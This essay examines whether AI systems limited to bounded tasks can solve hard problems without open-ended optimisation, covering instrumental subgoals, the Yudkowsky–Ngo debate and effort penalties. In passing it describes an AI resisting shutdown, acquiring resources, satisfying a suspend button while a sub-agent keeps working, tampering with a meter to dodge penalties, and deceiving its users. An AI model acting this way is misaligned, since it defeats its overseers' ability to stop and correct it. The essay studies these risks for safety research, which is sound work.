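# Bounded-task AI systems, and whether hard problems require open-ended optimisation

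## What a bounded task is and what is in dispute

A bounded-task AI system does one limited job with limited means and then stops. For more than a decade, some AI safety researchers have hoped to get the benefits of very capable AI from such systems, without building a machine that pursues long-range aims on its own. Others doubt that this is possible. They think that whatever makes a system able to solve hard problems also makes it look everywhere for useful means, so it will gather resources, improve itself and push past the limits its designers set.

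A health ministry might ask an AI system to design a drug for one disease within a month and for no more than a million dollars. Part of this work is already within reach. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions groups of AI agents that run tournaments of competing hypotheses to find new uses for existing drugs. A program like that could give chemists a list of candidates and then switch off.

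Developing a new drug takes more, because someone has to choose a target in the body, propose molecules, make them, test them and change course when the tests fail. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system may propose biological mechanisms very fast, but confirming them has to wait for physical processes such as chemical reactions. The essay *Tools versus agents* argues that software that only displays an answer is very effective for planning a road journey, but that a system that acts is much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. So a request with modest terms seems to call for a system that plans, spends money and acts in the world.

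### Tasks

Most of this debate relies on a definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of the subject, defines a task as a goal that an AI system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Once the task is done, further effort doesn't improve the result. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is instead an open-ended goal, with none of these limits and no stopping point. It covers all paperclips anywhere, at any future date, and each additional one improves the result, up to the greatest effort the system can exert.

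The ministry's request has a deadline and a budget, but it is not a bounded task until someone specifies what counts as success. If the ministry wants the best drug possible, the system can use the whole month and the whole million dollars, and it could use a second month too. If the ministry wants a molecule that binds to a given protein and passes four named safety tests, the system may finish in the second week and leave half the money unspent. A deadline limits how long the system can pursue an open-ended goal, but until then further effort is as useful as it would be without a deadline.

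The definition also leaves open how independently the system works. A reader of the Arbital entry complained that "task AI" makes people think of a passive system, when Yudkowsky means one that may act autonomously while doing its task.

### Optimisers, expected utility and instrumental subgoals

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well on some objective. A route planner, for example, searches among possible routes and returns the fastest one it finds. A general optimiser can search for ways to achieve its objective in any domain, not only the one it was built for. A route planner is not a general optimiser because it can only choose among routes.

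Plans have uncertain results, so the usual score is expected utility: the score of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. For a policy $\pi$ (a rule for what to do in each situation) and outcomes $o$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\,U(o).$$

Suppose that a working drug scores 1, a drug that gives partial relief scores 0.4 and a failure scores 0. A plan with a 60% chance of a working drug, and otherwise failure, has an expected utility of 0.6. A plan with a 30% chance of a working drug and a 50% chance of partial relief has an expected utility of 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5. A system that maximises expected utility picks the first plan.

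This way of scoring can undo a limit that looks perfectly firm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers the goal "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, a maximiser of expected utility can spend more resources on checking that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Then it can check again. Every round adds less than the one before, but if the effort costs the system nothing that it counts, and no other action scores higher, the checking goes on, and so does the acquisition of resources to pay for it. (Yudkowsky's enchanted broomstick, which floods a workshop to make sure of one full cauldron, has the same trouble.)

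Arbital also gives a more exact test, under which a goal is not a task if there is an endless series of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$, each requiring more effort than the last and each better by the system's own criterion. Whether such a series exists depends on how the system chooses as well as on how the goal is worded. "Make 32 paperclips" is open-ended for a maximiser, but it is probably a task for a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Subroutines need checking too, because one that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible would be an open-ended optimiser inside a bounded one.

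An instrumental subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with many different goals. Money is an everyday example, since it helps whether one wants to cure a disease or open a restaurant. Bostrom lists five kinds for advanced AI systems: staying in existence, keeping present goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and acquiring resources. The fear about the drug request is largely that the system would pursue such subgoals, because more computing power, a second laboratory and not being switched off before it finished would all help it search for a molecule.

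But Bostrom's claim has conditions that matter for bounded tasks. The reason to stay in existence applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Becoming more intelligent takes time and effort, and an agent with good advisers may not need to. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva settles on a rock and then digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to value self-enhancement very highly in one special case, when it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human). An agent with a bounded goal does not meet the first of these two conditions.

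Limiting a system's goal may not remove enough of its reason to acquire resources. Bostrom also argues that an agent that cared only about one small volume of space could still have reason to harvest resources far outside it, to build defences around the volume and computers to plan its use. The argument depends on the extra resources being very easy to get. The ministry's system has a million dollars to spend, so they are not easy for it to get unless it finds a way around its budget.

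### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue aims that may be very long-term. A tool is software that isn't designed to be goal-directed, such as the route planner.

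The names "oracle", "genie" and "sovereign" have been applied to ordinary machines. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, repeats Bostrom's remark that pocket calculators are already narrow oracles of superhuman ability, and a commenter there classifies industrial robots as genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Bostrom does not think the types differ in what they can ultimately achieve, because each can more or less emulate the others. If a person asks an oracle every hour what to do next, and does it, the oracle becomes close to a sovereign that acts through that person.

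Yudkowsky argues for the task-directed type on the grounds that it would be easier to build safely. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability) describes a system that follows a series of limited orders from people, a genie in Bostrom's scheme, and compares it with a sovereign. The task-directed system can ask its users questions before and during each job, and each job comes to an end. It needs only as much power as the job requires, so designers can in principle cap its abilities, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its designers also have less to specify. A description of "cure cancer" that rules out killing the patients is difficult to write, but probably less difficult than a complete account of what is good.

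Yudkowsky writes that switching from a sovereign to a task system might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The switch also creates a new danger, because whoever gives the orders will be tempted to misuse them for as long as the system is in service. He advises researchers to think about sovereigns first, so that they have a full list of problems before they ask which ones a limited system avoids.

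Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the gain in the comments under the entry. He asked readers to imagine a genie that works safely with human involvement, and a copy that consults the human only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the human would have said. He argued that the copy fails catastrophically only if its predictions are wrong or the original would have failed too, and that most wrong predictions look harmless. He added that the original needs a person in every medium- or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. Yudkowsky answered that avoiding needless side effects, and reporting large ones for a human to check, is plausibly much easier to specify than all of human value. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is a lot harder to build.

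Christiano's objection about human time is the more concrete of the two, but it applies much more strongly to some bounded tasks than to others. The drug request needs one careful instruction and perhaps a few dozen questions. Running a pharmaceutical company through a sequence of such requests would need many more, and a rival whose system didn't consult people would move faster.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

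People on both sides use the word "open-ended" for different things, sometimes within one text. Genewein and colleagues apply it to a search process that performs better and better in general as it gets more computation, and also to goals such as general scientific progress, which they suggest as a yardstick for systems too capable for ordinary tests. They treat recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, as a further matter. That makes three meanings:

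- an open-ended goal, which more effort always serves a little better;
- an open-ended search, which may use any means in any domain;
- open-ended learning or self-improvement, which has no point at which the system is good enough.

A system can have one of these without the others. A chess engine that has to find the strongest move has, for practical purposes, an open-ended goal. More computation keeps finding slightly better moves, and the search ends when time runs out. Genewein and colleagues note that even strong engines search only a small part of the possibilities, because exhaustive search would become infeasible at levels of play far below theirs. But the engine's only means are legal moves, and if its software is fixed, it learns nothing during the game. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for stopping short of AGI and building controllable tools, places the Go program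 AlphaGo in this category, describing it as capable, narrow and easy to control.

A theorem prover is close to the reverse. Its goal is fully closed, because a formal proof either passes the checker or does not, and a second proof of the same theorem adds nothing. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) accordingly studies such programs as oracles with limited abilities. The prover may still run forever on a statement that has no proof, even though its goal is closed. Its means are the rules of inference. If its developers let it train on its own proofs and go on to harder theorems year after year, its learning is open-ended, but its goal for each theorem is still closed and its means are just as narrow.

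Another example is a research laboratory under contract for one molecule. The goal is limited and the contract has an end date, but the search for means is wide open. The staff may build an instrument, borrow a method from physics, hire a statistician or buy computing time. Of the three examples, this is the closest to the drug request, and human institutions manage it routinely. It shows that a limited goal and an open search can go together. But we can infer little from it about how an artificial optimiser would behave in the same position, because the laboratory's staff have lives outside the contract and are bound by laws.

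The meanings are also connected, and the worry about bounded tasks comes mostly from these connections. *Tools want to become agents* supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan that stays within its owner's resources. One of those resources is the AI system itself, which is clever and could improve itself, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The request is bounded and the system only gives advice, but an open search over means can still lead to self-improvement and independent action. This cannot happen with the chess engine, because its only options are moves on the board.

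### Two questions and five limits

The dispute is whether a system that solves hard problems must be open-ended in any of the three senses. Yudkowsky gave an early reason to think so in his reply to proposals for oracles, which *Superintelligence 15* reproduces. He argued that even a system that only answers questions has to plan how to acquire knowledge, choose from an immense space of possible answers, and improve its own code until it is intelligent enough to do this well, all of which is powerful optimisation. If he is right, an oracle needs an open search and a good deal of self-improvement, but it does not follow that its self-improvement must be endless or that its goal must always reward more effort.

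The other question is whether designers can limit a system without losing the capability that makes it useful. The task performance lost to a limit is its capability cost. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues give a general reason to expect such a loss. Assumptions built into a system shrink its search and help it learn from less data, but they typically also cap how well it can do across a broad range of tasks, and when the assumptions are strong, more computation does not lift the cap. This argument is about general ability, however, and the ministry wants one drug, so the cap may not affect its task. *Keep the Future Human* raises a different concern, that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In that case, a limit might barely reduce performance but also give little protection.

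Designers can limit a system in five ways, all of which could apply to the drug request. A limit on the goal replaces "the best drug" with "a molecule that passes these tests". A limit on the horizon restricts how far into the future the system's objective counts outcomes, so outcomes after the delivery date don't affect its choices. A limit on the domain confines it to chemistry and biology and excludes finance, computer security and the psychology of its users. A limit on the power to act lets it write down molecules and protocols while human chemists decide what to make. A limit on the resource budget fixes how much computation, time and money it can use. The ministry's one-month limit applies to the budget and not the horizon, because a system can stop work after thirty days and still have chosen everything it did for the sake of results thirty years away. *Reframing Superintelligence*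 (Drexler, 2019) proposes splitting the job among many separate services, which can combine several of these limits.

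## The argument that hard problems need a general optimiser

Yudkowsky's reply about oracles, that even answering questions takes a good deal of planning and search, is part of a broader argument that applies to all five limits. It has five steps:

1. In a hard problem, the plans that work are a tiny share of all possible plans.
2. A system can find such rare plans only by a search that predicts the consequences of what it might do.
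3. Hard problems bring obstacles that nobody foresaw, so the system needs general skill at getting round obstacles, and it needs to persist.
4. Many of the plans that work run through instrumental subgoals, such as getting money, computing power or influence.
5. So a system that finds such plans already has what makes an optimiser dangerous, whether it carries out the plans itself or gives them to people.

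Yudkowsky defended most of these steps in 2021, in a written debate with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moderated it. Yudkowsky claimed that the conclusion holds for the systems that current training methods are likely to produce first, not for every possible system. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, one could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. This is possible in principle, but any ordinary way of training a system to drive red cars will also teach it to drive blue ones.

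### Rare plans and guided search

Suppose that a plan for the ministry's drug consists of twelve decisions, each with ten options. That makes 10<sup>12</sup> possible plans. Suppose also that exactly one of them works and that a computer can check a plan in one second. If it draws plans at random, it needs a trillion draws on average, which takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{s}}{3.156\times 10^{7}\ \text{s per year}} \approx 31{,}700\ \text{years}.$$

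A million computers would finish in under twelve days, so speed can sometimes make up for a lack of insight. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With twelve more decisions of the same kind, and still only one plan that works, the million computers would need about 32 billion years. And nobody can check a plan for a drug in one second if that means making and testing the molecule.

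Now suppose the computer can tell, after each decision, whether the partial plan can still lead to the working plan. This ability alone reduces the search to at most ten checks per decision, one for each option, or 120 checks across the twelve decisions, and the computer finishes in two minutes.

The claim that working plans are rare is the best-supported step of the argument, because it follows from arithmetic for any problem with a long chain of decisions and few solutions. But we usually don't know how rare they are in a real problem. Thousands of molecules might satisfy the ministry, and a mistake in the third decision might be easy to repair in the ninth.

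It is less clear that the guidance has to come from predicting consequences, since a system can also remember what worked before. Yudkowsky himself gave the example of a cat that fails to catch a mouse. Many small parts of its brain change a little, and next time it reacts differently, using the results of past search instead of considering possible plans. He also allowed that a "shallow" AI system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a vast stock of memorised proof patterns with a very deep search, although he wasn't sure this would work.

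So the second step is sound if it means that a successful search must use information about consequences. But the argument needs a further reason to conclude that the system must work out those consequences itself as it searches.

### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues proved, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. In the theorem, "world model" means a set of estimates of the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of model.

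The theorem assumes a simple kind of environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent is a policy that receives a goal and then picks actions without randomness. Goals may require a sequence of results, such as reaching one state and then another, and the depth $n$ of a goal measures how much planning ahead it takes. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, its chance of success must come within a fraction $\delta$ of the best possible:

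$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi').$$

Anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch what it does can estimate the transition probabilities. For a fixed $\delta$, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an agent that can handle goals a hundred times as deep gives estimates about ten times as accurate.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. In one example, a button lights a lamp with some unknown probability. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways: the lamp lights at most 40 times in 100 presses, or it lights more than 40 times. The agent must commit to one option with its first move, and a capable agent will pick the more likely one. The experimenter repeats the offer with 41, 42 and so on. The number at which the agent switches options shows roughly what probability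 its behaviour relies on, so a switch at 70 means a probability of about 0.7. Longer runs of presses give a more precise estimate because the share of presses that light the lamp varies less from run to run.

The result doesn't apply to agents with very short horizons. An agent that only cares about the result of its next action needs to know which button is most likely to light the lamp now, but not whether the chance is 0.9 or 0.2. Its choices therefore don't reveal the probabilities, and it may contain no world model at all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the other conditions, extending the result to environments that the agent can only partly see, randomness and less general agents.

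This supports the second step, because an agent skilled at many multi-step goals has predictive knowledge, even if nobody designed it to. But the theorem does not show that the agent searches through plans. The knowledge can be spread through its policy, as it is in the cat's reflexes, without any part of the agent comparing possible futures.

The environment can also be very small. An agent that can achieve every goal on a chessboard must contain a model of chess, but it doesn't need a model of electricity bills or chess players.

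A world model also does not give an agent an open-ended goal. *General agents contain world models* explains that a planner derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while the theorem derives the world model from a policy and its goals. The goals come from outside the agent. An agent could meet all the theorem's conditions by achieving each goal it receives and then waiting for the next. The conclusion that general problem-solvers seek resources without end therefore requires a further assumption about what they pursue.

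### Obstacles and persistence

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett made a long version of the argument in 2024, about AI systems that do new science on the scale of curing cancer. They call a task hard when very few of a huge number of possible courses of action succeed, people can describe the outcome they want but not the steps to it, and the obstacles are many, varied and unfamiliar.

Proponents of the argument expect a system to work out consequences as it goes along, partly because this is far more efficient than storing responses in advance. A project that can go wrong in ten ways at each of thirty points has 10<sup>30</sup> possible histories, and nobody can prepare a response to each of them. The system can instead store the desired outcome and compute a way round each obstacle when it appears. This also covers kinds of obstacle that never appeared in training, for which stored responses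 would be useless.

Gillen and Barnett use a simple formal test for goals of this sort. Let $a$ be the system's early actions, $s$ the state of the world some time later and $g$ the goal. The goal concerns outcomes if

$$I(a; g \mid s) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one learns about one quantity by observing another, and $\varepsilon$ is small. Once we know how things turned out, knowing what the system did tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. "Bake a good cake" passes this test, since one can judge the cake by tasting it. "Follow this recipe exactly" does not, because the finished cake can't show whether the cook stirred forty times.

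They expect a capable system to have goals of the first kind, perhaps with constraints on its actions as well, and to pursue them well enough for hard tasks without being close to a perfect maximiser. However, a goal can meet the test without being endless, as "Produce one molecule that passes these four tests" does.

*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, makes the same argument. It defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, and treats problem-solving over a long time horizon as essentially the same thing. Its example is the chess engine Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but keeps choosing moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent does. If the opponent blocks one line of attack, Stockfish finds another. MIRI thinks that AI systems will need the same fixed aim and flexible means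 for any long and complicated job, because unexpected events will keep disrupting their plans.

MIRI concludes from this that the persistence which makes a system useful will also make it resist its operators. If the system's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall, and so is any attempt to change the goal or switch the system off.

The example of Stockfish does not support the claim that a strong search makes a system resist being shut down. Its search produces flexible and relentless play, but anyone can close the program in the middle of a winning attack, because the only obstacles it represents are chess positions. Its goal also ends with the game. MIRI grants that goal-oriented behaviour alone does not make a superintelligence, and it worries about systems whose search covers the world, including the off switch.

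Soares described the difficulty for such systems by comparing a good plan to a laser that has to hit a narrow, distant target. The system must refocus the beam when there is fog and redirect it when there are mirrors, but its designers want it to leave the beam alone when the fog or mirrors come from its operators. He thought this was a very unnatural thing to ask for. I find no proof of that in his account. People can manage it, as when a contractor works around a shortage of bricks but stops when the client cancels the job. The need for skill with obstacles does not settle whether training reliably gives an AI system the same disposition.

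### Plans that other people carry out

*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by Raemon, paraphrases an argument that the alignment researcher John Wentworth made in conversation. Wentworth holds that if all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, one of Bostrom's instrumental subgoals. Most of these resource-acquiring plans would do so in ways that are hostile to human values. His reason is that the general method of pursuing an outcome by whatever means work is fairly simple to specify, but human values are very complicated, so few working plans will respect them by luck.

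The list contains only plans, not agents. An oracle that only prints a plan still has to choose that plan from the list. Wentworth therefore attributes the danger to the difficulty of the search, and thinks it is a mistake to look for it only in the system that decides or acts.

Raemon doubts that people reviewing the plans to throw out the bad ones could always tell which ones are bad, and adds that they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. How well review works depends heavily on the share of working plans that are harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% are harmful, and that reviewers catch 99% of the harmful ones and never reject a good one. Out of 10,000 working plans, they approve 99 harmful ones and 100 good ones, so about half of what they approve is harmful. If only 50% of working plans are harmful, the same reviewers approve 50 harmful plans and 5,000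 good ones, so about 1% of what they approve is harmful.

Nobody has measured what share of working plans involve harmful instrumental subgoals, and the share depends on how a system generates its plans. Wentworth counts over all possible plans, but a system that learned from human writing draws mostly on the kinds of plan people make, which is a very different sample. Raemon points out, however, that training an oracle to give plans that seem reasonable might only teach it to hide the harm. Acquiring resources is also often harmless. The ministry's chemists, for example, have to buy reagents, and MIRI itself remarks that what looks like power-seeking in one setting would count as "good hustle" in another. Many working plans plausibly involve instrumental subgoals, but the claim that most of them do so harmfully rests on intuition.

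In an argument about the same case, Ngo suggested a system that writes plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans, and what difference it made that its output passed through people. If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, it hardly matters for safety whether the DNA sequence goes straight to a laboratory or someone retypes it into an email.

Ngo then refined the proposal. His planner would solve hypothetical problems, so its plans would aim at outcomes, but the planner would not choose its words to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was conceivable and would be somewhat less dangerous. He objected that training might not produce it, and that anyone could turn it into the dangerous kind by giving it the real world as its hypothetical problem.

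This exchange covers two dangers. One is that a plan could harm the people who follow it, which is possible with plans from any source, even a book. The other is that the planner could deceive its users or resist being switched off, which also requires it to select its outputs for their effects on the real world. Yudkowsky expected training to produce such planners, but he said more than once that he had trouble explaining why to people who didn't already share his picture of intelligence.

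### Ngo's list of tasks

Ngo did not dispute that arbitrarily capable optimisers are dangerous. His doubts were about the first systems to surpass people at something useful. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and competition with other humans, and hardly at all for science, so he thought it should be easier to build a system with Einstein's ability at science than one with the same ability at taking over the world. A system might understand the world better than any person and still be much less agentic, by which he meant that it would lack large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for long. A system trained only to run experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week.

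Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not train humans for nuclear power either. It selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting abilities also let humans build reactors. As for short attention, he recalled a language model that handled text about ten times as long as the passages it was trained on.

In the comments under Raemon's post, Ngo, who doubted the argument about curing cancer, tested it by substituting other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. In each case, the argument is that working plans are rare, a search has to find them, and more resources would help.

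The conclusion is plainly false for chess, since chess programs search through moves and evaluate the results without threatening anyone. Ngo thought that it very likely fails for the poem and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede it for the galaxy. He wanted to know which feature of the tasks in between makes the argument start to work. People need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but they are also poor at many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess. Less agentic systems might also beat them at curing cancer. So for each task he asked how agentic the *first* system able to do it must be.

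Several commenters tried to say which tasks an AI could do safely. One proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a company is hard and not at all isolated. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

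Another commenter argued that chess is safe only because programmers can describe the whole space of moves and give the program no other means. A person who had to win at chess would get a copy of Stockfish rather than learn the game, and a general AI system told to be the best at chess might likewise look for resources. Someone else imagined an oracle that advises its user to ask the opposing grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, which hints at an affair and frightens him into losing. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do the tasks better. But a system can play superb chess without such tricks, so selecting systems for superb chess need not produce one that uses them. A highly agentic system would also misbehave on almost any task, so we can learn very little from its misbehaviour about what a particular task requires.

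The best of these replies concerns the company. A program that only trades shares might build up a billion dollars, but if the company has to make a real product in an established industry, the system must outwit competitors, and from there it is a short step to noticing that it could outwit people in general. Unlike chess, this task requires the system to model human beings, but the reply does not show how large the step is from outwitting competitors to noticing that it could outwit anyone else.

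Ngo did not expect the first AI systems that do groundbreaking science to be narrow. He hoped they would be much better at science than at gaining power, whereas humans took over the world without having proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### The list in late 2026

Chess was settled long before Ngo wrote, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), people using AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

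Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks, with Alpöge directing the search towards certain avenues and Claude proposing and developing the arguments. Alpöge wrote in a note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A person therefore supplied part of the long-range direction, though apparently less towards the end.

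The result fits Ngo's guess that this task does not require a dangerous system. Gillen and Barnett include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among their examples of hard science. One reader cited the result in objecting to them, saying that the AI systems involved had, as far as anyone could tell, behaved well and attempted nothing like a takeover. That is a fair objection to their choice of example, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who had told Ngo in 2021 that superhuman theorem-proving might well be possible without much agency. He thought science was harder to make safe because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and people have to judge the results.

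The proof came from Claude, a general model that also writes software and can discuss almost anything, rather than from a specialised prover. This favours Yudkowsky, because the model's ability to do mathematics arrived together with many others, as we would expect from his comparison with red and blue cars. Good behaviour on one project is also little evidence of what the same model would do with a task that rewarded outwitting people.

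No AI system has cured cancer, solved the alignment problem or taken over a country, so the tasks on which Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree remain untested. Unlike these tasks, mathematics also allows people to know that a result is correct without fully understanding it. Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in his proof, according to Techno-Science, but the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers on it. They used an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not reach the checkers. A ministry that received a 17-million-line plan for a drug would have no such checker, and would have to trust the plan or test the drug on patients.

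## Limiting the goal, and making a system stop at good enough

Limiting the goal seems the least demanding of the five limits, but it does not by itself make a maximiser stop. Once the ministry's system has a molecule that binds to the protein and passes the four safety tests, it should need no more money or computers. But laboratory tests can be wrong, so the system can never be certain that its molecule passes, and a maximiser will keep working to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

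### Why the cauldron is never certainly full

Yudkowsky's enchanted broom comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse sets it to fill a cauldron. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk by Nate Soares, gives the broom this score:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

Arbital adds a deadline of one o'clock and counts the cauldron as full at 90%. The goal now concerns a single vessel, ends at a fixed time and never pays more than 1. The broom doesn't earn a point for every bucket. It still floods the workshop, and the reason lies in the expectation. Because the score is either 1 or 0, the expected utility of a policy is simply the probability that it leaves the cauldron full:

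$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = 1 \cdot P(\text{full} \mid \pi) + 0 \cdot P(\text{not full} \mid \pi) = P(\text{full} \mid \pi).$$

This probability never reaches 1, however many times the broom checks. Its camera may be faulty, its memory may hold a false record, the cauldron may have a slow leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. A system that reasons sensibly about evidence gives each of these possibilities some small probability.

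Suppose that the broom puts the probability of a full cauldron at 0.999, which leaves a doubt of 0.001, and that each further check halves the doubt. A check here means looking again and adding water if the level is low. (Looking alone would gain nothing on average, since the broom can't expect in advance that its estimate will go up.) The gain from check number $k$ is

$$\frac{0.001}{2^{k-1}} - \frac{0.001}{2^{k}} = \frac{0.001}{2^{k}},$$

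so the gains are 0.0005, 0.00025, 0.000125 and so on. All of them together come to only 0.001, but none of them is zero. As long as effort is free, the broom therefore goes on checking, like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

Soares distinguishes two mistakes in Mickey's program. Mickey left out most of what he cares about, since his own score would include something like −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. He also told the broom to maximise its expected score. If he corrected only the first mistake, the broom would avoid flooding the workshop but would keep checking that the cauldron was full. If he corrected only the second, it might stop early but still fill the cauldron destructively. With both mistakes, the broom would flood the workshop to raise its expected score by one millionth. An agent that counts only the results of one short episode has less time to do this, but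 the same reasoning applies within the episode.

### Putting a price on effort

The obvious remedy is to charge for effort. Let each check cost 0.0001, in the same units as the score.

| Check | Doubt left | Gain | Gain minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00015 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.000025 |
| 4 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 | −0.0000375 |

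The broom stops after three checks, although it is still a maximiser. The penalty for each check doesn't have to be very accurate. If Mickey sets it a thousand times too low, the broom makes 13 checks instead of three. The mistake matters more when checks reduce doubt more slowly. If the doubt after $k$ checks is $0.001/(k+1)$, the broom with the low penalty makes 99. But with the original penalty, the broom never plans more than ten checks, whatever the pattern of returns, because it loses 0.0001 of utility for each check and has only 0.001 left to gain.

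The same ceiling also limits what the system can do. Before the broom has poured any water, it can gain at most 1, so it will accept at most 10,000 units of work and will refuse a job that needs 20,000. The work needed to fill a cauldron is easy to estimate, but nobody knows how much a new drug will take. If the ministry sets the penalty for each unit of work too high, the system does nothing. If it sets the penalty low enough to allow for bad luck, the system can also do a lot of work that nobody wanted.

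A harder problem is deciding what counts as effort. If the ministry penalises the system for using its own computing time, the system can hire a contractor or run the work on someone else's computers. If the ministry also penalises spending money, the system can ask for favours, or skip a slow precaution and leave other people to bear the risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Soares quotes, observes that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can influence, optimisation often pushes the others to extreme values. Penalising three kinds of effort adds three variables to the objective but leaves the rest unconstrained.

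Soares gives an example of such a loophole in his discussion of off switches. Mickey adds a button, and the broom now scores 1 for being suspended when the button is on. The broom might meet the technical definition of "suspended" while a second agent, which it built earlier, carries on filling the cauldron. The same trick would get around a penalty for effort, because the second agent's buckets would not count unless Mickey penalised the broom for everything it sets in motion. To do that, he would have to compare the world with what it would have been if the broom had never acted, which is much harder than counting buckets. If the score depends on a meter reading, tampering with the meter may be the broom's easiest way to reduce its penalty.

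None of this matters much for a theorem prover that is penalised for each step of inference, since it can only apply rules of inference and so can't switch to a resource that carries no penalty. Penalties are therefore most reliable where the system already has a narrow range of means to search. The drug request needs an open search, so the penalties would have to cover many things that the designers may not have thought of.

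### Perfect chess and open-ended parts

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls a conversation from about 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who was chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky said that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might have the subgoal of turning the resources of the universe into computers.

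Chess is a very limited setting, with 64 squares and three possible results, but the goal of perfect play puts no limit on effort. As Soares notes in the MIRI talk, programmers know how to solve chess with an arbitrarily large computer, by building the whole tree of possible games and working backwards from the ends. No real computer can come close to finishing the tree, so a machine that must guarantee the best move can use every computer it gets. A machine that must beat a particular grandmaster with a probability of 0.95 needs only a laptop. Unlike an ordinary chess engine, Minsky's machine must also be able to act away from the board.

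The ministry's system could easily have open-ended subprocesses too. It probably contains programs that schedule experiments, manage memory and predict how molecules bind. Each has its own objective, and an engineer is more likely to write "minimise the prediction error" than "get the error below 2% and stop".

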